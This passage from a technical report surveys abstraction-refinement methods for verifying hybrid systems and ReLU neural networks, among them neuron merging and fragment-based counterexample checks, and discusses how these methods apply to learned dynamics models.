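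2. A precise check encloses all solutions in polyhedra and intersects them with the next cell. If only part of that cell is reachable, the tool splits it.

The coarse check is valid only if the optimiser finds the global minimum. Otherwise it could delete a real transition.

The tool can save more time by testing fragments of a path, because if no run can follow two consecutive transitions, no run can follow any path that contains them. Short fragments also require fewer splits. Splitting every cell between the entry and exit of a loop creates a new counterexample that goes round the loop, which refuting a shorter fragment can avoid.

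The table shows the results on the car and on a cruise-control system that must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. CheckMate is an earlier tool that refines the whole abstraction at once.

| Example | Method | Counterexamples | Precise checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | precise checks only | 3 | 5 | 185 s |
| Car | coarse check first | 3 | 3 | 69 s |
| Car | coarse check first, with fragments | 2 | 1 | 20 s |
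| Cruise control | CheckMate | – | – | 728 s |
| Cruise control | coarse check first | 46 | 11 | 495 s |
| Cruise control | coarse check first, with fragments | 10 | 1 | 43 s |

Fragments account for most of the gain on cruise control, where the final abstraction had 15 cells with them and 29 without. These are only two examples, each with few continuous variables.

Testing fragments can also lead the tool to the wrong split. On the small network's path A→B→C→D, the fragment A→B→C is spurious, and refuting it leads to the right split, in B. The fragment B→C→D is also spurious, because states that move from B to C arrive below 2.25, and only states at 2.375 or above move from C to D. A tool that began with this fragment would split C, which cannot finish the proof, as the worked example showed. For a learned dynamics model, it is therefore safer to test fragments from the start of the path.

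Less precision can sometimes make the refinement loop finish. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about whether the string MI can be turned into MU. The rules allow adding U after a final I, doubling everything after the M, replacing III with U, and deleting UU. With exact successor sets, refinement never ends. But every rule either preserves the number of I's modulo 3 or doubles it. An over-approximation that tracks only this number starts at 1 and can alternate between 1 and 2, but never reaches 0, the value for MU, so three cells are enough to prove that MU is unreachable. Finding the right quantity to track is difficult, and here it took human insight.

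### Separating predicates and decidable classes

Alur, Dang and Ivančić independently developed a similar method and published a full account in 2006. They define cells by linear predicates and look for new predicates that rule out a spurious counterexample. The states that runs reach along the counterexample's path do not overlap with the states from which the path can continue. If each set is a single polytope, a flat boundary can always separate them, and being on one side of that boundary becomes the new predicate. If either set consists of several polytopes, one boundary may not be enough.

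Clarke and colleagues say their method splits only one cell, while the method of Alur and colleagues refines all modes at once. The 2003 version of Alur's method also required linear hybrid systems, so it could not run the cruise-control example.

Neither method guarantees termination in general, but some restricted classes of hybrid system have a suitable finite abstraction. In a timed automaton, all continuous variables are clocks that run at the same speed, and the automaton can only reset them or compare them with whole numbers. With one clock and no constant above 2, six cells are enough: 0, between 0 and 1, 1, between 1 and 2, 2, and above 2. All states in a cell allow the same future sequences of modes, so reachability is decidable. Reachability is also decidable for initialised rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate of change stays between constant limits and the automaton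 resets the variable whenever those limits change. Without the reset rule, reachability is undecidable.

A learned dynamics model rarely fits these classes, because its next state depends on a weighted sum of the current variables and the network does not reset those variables when a neuron switches. The bounded-horizon and robustness conditions discussed earlier are more useful for these models.

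Later hybrid-system tools have concentrated on computing tighter reachable sets. The 2026 ARCH-COMP report on linear dynamics covers two, CORA and JuliaReach, on eight benchmark problems. Both work mainly by propagating sets of states forward, so they rely on counterexamples much less than the 2003 methods did. Bound propagation can also propagate sets of states forward through learned models.

### Merging and restoring neurons in a single network

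In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) abstract the network itself. They aim to prove that a ReLU network's single output N(x) never exceeds a limit c for inputs in a given region. Their tool builds a smaller network whose output is at least N(x) for every input, so if the smaller network stays within the limit, the original does too.

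The tool first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies, without changing the network's output. All of a copy's outgoing weights have the same sign, and raising the copy's value either always raises the final output or always lowers it. The tool can then merge two copies of the same type in the same layer. For each incoming connection, it keeps the larger of the two weights if higher values raise the output, and the smaller if they lower it. It adds the outgoing weights.

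Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give a small example:

N(x) = 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x).

Merging the two neurons gives 7·ReLU(10x). For inputs from 20 to 21, the original network outputs at most 714, but the merged network outputs at least 1,400. If the limit is 800, the verifier returns a counterexample such as x = 20. Replaying it takes one evaluation of the original network, which gives 680, so the counterexample is spurious. The tool then separates a neuron from its merged group, which in this case restores the original network.

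Refinement only separates merged neurons, so after finitely many rounds the abstract network is equivalent to the original, and a complete verifier's answer is final. Termination is therefore certain in principle, but the last query may be as hard as the original problem, or harder because of the extra copies of neurons.

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on 45 aircraft-advisory networks with 300 hidden neurons each, using the verifier Marabou with and without abstraction. On 90 queries with a 20-hour limit, abstraction increased the number solved from 35 to 58. On the queries that both versions solved, the median time fell from 63,671 to 1,045 seconds. But the abstract networks used to settle these queries had 385 neurons on average, more than the 310 in the originals. On 900 easier queries about small input changes, the version with abstraction was usually much faster but solved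 only 805, while Marabou alone solved 893.

### Later improvements

In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) reduce the number of copies per neuron from four to two. They can also freeze a neuron by replacing it with its upper or lower bound. For one input in their example, the true output is 5, merging two neurons gives 15, and freezing one gives 7. Their tool, NARv, solved 886 of 900 queries at the largest of four input perturbations, while the two versions of Elboher and colleagues' tool solved 327 and 233. At the smallest perturbation, all three solved about 98% or more, but NARv averaged 50 seconds, compared with 629 and 1,373 for the other two. The method helped less on easy problems, and it was slower than Marabou alone with the smallest perturbations of handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues call recurrent networks an open problem.

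Cohen and colleagues instead make the property on the abstract network easier to prove. In the example above, the merged output exceeds the original by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 for every input in the region. They therefore raise the limit from 800 to 1,486. The merged network's output is at most 1,470, so the property holds without refinement.

This example also exposes a weakness, because to calculate the difference the tool had to prove that the original output is at most 714, which already proves the property. The same happens whenever the tool calculates the difference by subtracting an upper bound u on the original output from a lower bound l on the abstract output. The new limit is then c + l − u. Since the abstract output is at least l, it can stay within this limit only if u ≤ c, which already proves the property.

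In their experiments, the number of queries finished rose from 1,618 to 2,674. On the aircraft networks, however, the method finished 397 queries with interval arithmetic, the same number as the older tool, and 851 with tighter symbolic bounds. Much of the gain may therefore come from bound propagation rather than from combining it with merging. This agrees with α,β-CROWN's success in the recent network competitions.

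### The four settings side by side

The sizes in the table are those of the systems discussed in the report, not upper limits.

| | Software | Hybrid systems | Single network | Learned dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of predicates | conditions in the code; interpolants | modes; reachable sets; separating boundaries | none, since refinement restores neurons | cuts between reached and bad states; witnesses from a solver |
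| Cost of replay | one solver query for the path | enclosing solutions of differential equations | one evaluation of the network | running the network can confirm a path; refuting one needs enclosures or a query with one copy of the network per step |
| What forces termination | nothing in general; a finite list of predicates limits the search | a finite bisimulation, in special classes | the finite number of neurons | nothing in general; a safety margin with a bounded horizon, or robustness, with small enough cells |
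| Typical size | C programs, including drivers | 3 continuous variables, 7 to 9 modes | 150 to 600 hidden neurons | 2 to 5 state variables, up to 500 hidden neurons |
| Is the verified object the deployed one? | mostly, apart from the compiler and the modelled surroundings | no, the equations model a machine | yes, apart from rounding | no, the network predicts an environment |

The refinement loop for single networks has the strongest termination guarantee because it checks only one evaluation of the network. For a learned dynamics model, restoring every neuron still leaves the original reachability problem, which is undecidable.

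Merging could still help with individual transitions. To enclose the image of a cell, a tool could build one small network that bounds each next-state variable from above and another that bounds it from below. If the bounds were too loose to exclude a transition, the tool could restore neurons without adding cells, and this loop would always end. Taking the larger weight when merging neurons can lower the output if their inputs are negative, so the state variables would first have to be shifted to be nonnegative. None of the three papers on merging tests this use.

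### What carries over without readable code

Lazy exploration carries over to learned models because it needs no source text. A tool can start from the initial cells, enclose their images, and create only the cells that these images touch. This matters more for learned models than for programs because uniform grids are large. The order of checks from hybrid systems also carries over. A tool can try interval arithmetic first, then CROWN, and call a solver only when both are inconclusive.

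Checkable proofs, which are already used in software verification, can also be used for learned models. For many C tasks in SV-COMP, a claim of safety earns points only if a separate validator confirms a correctness witness, typically a list of loop invariants. In 2026, the organisers cut the validators' time limit for these witnesses from 15 minutes to 5 to encourage proofs that are easier to check than to find. For a learned model, the set of reachable cells can serve as the witness. To check the one-split proof for the small network, another tool needs to enclose only the images of [0, 1) and [1, 1.6875), without repeating the search that found the cut.

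Interpolation carries over in part. A ReLU network consists of linear constraints and case distinctions, so a path it cannot follow has interpolants over the state variables. These interpolants can separate reached states from bad ones without either set being computed first. But each case distinction in the proof can add another "and" or "or" to the interpolant, and a network may require thousands of case distinctions. The resulting cell can have a very complicated shape, which bound propagation can't use directly.

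Software verifiers also have a reason to prefer short predicates, because programmers write loops with simple conditions such as i < n, and the invariants that make these loops safe are often just as simple. Training gives no reason to expect a boundary like x < 1.6875 to have a simple form or a round number. For networks, preferring cuts midway between reached and bad states seems more natural, although it can also fail.

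A software verifier can keep a predicate only at the program lines where it is relevant. A learned dynamics model has no comparable division, because it is like a program with one line, "replace x with f(x)", that runs repeatedly. Its linear pieces are usually too numerous to serve as lines. A tool can instead restrict a predicate to one cell or one time step, but it has to discover where the restriction is useful. Weakest preconditions also depend on readable code, since they stay short only when each assignment is short. This helps explain why nuXmv made so little progress on safety proofs when Vinzent and colleagues gave it a network written as ordinary transition conditions.

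The last row of the table affects how useful a finished proof is. A driver verifier replaces the operating system with a simplified model, so software proofs also depend on assumptions about the driver's environment. But programmers can inspect the driver's own code, and replaying a violation usually leads them to a line they can correct. A violation in a learned dynamics model may be only an error in the model's predictions.
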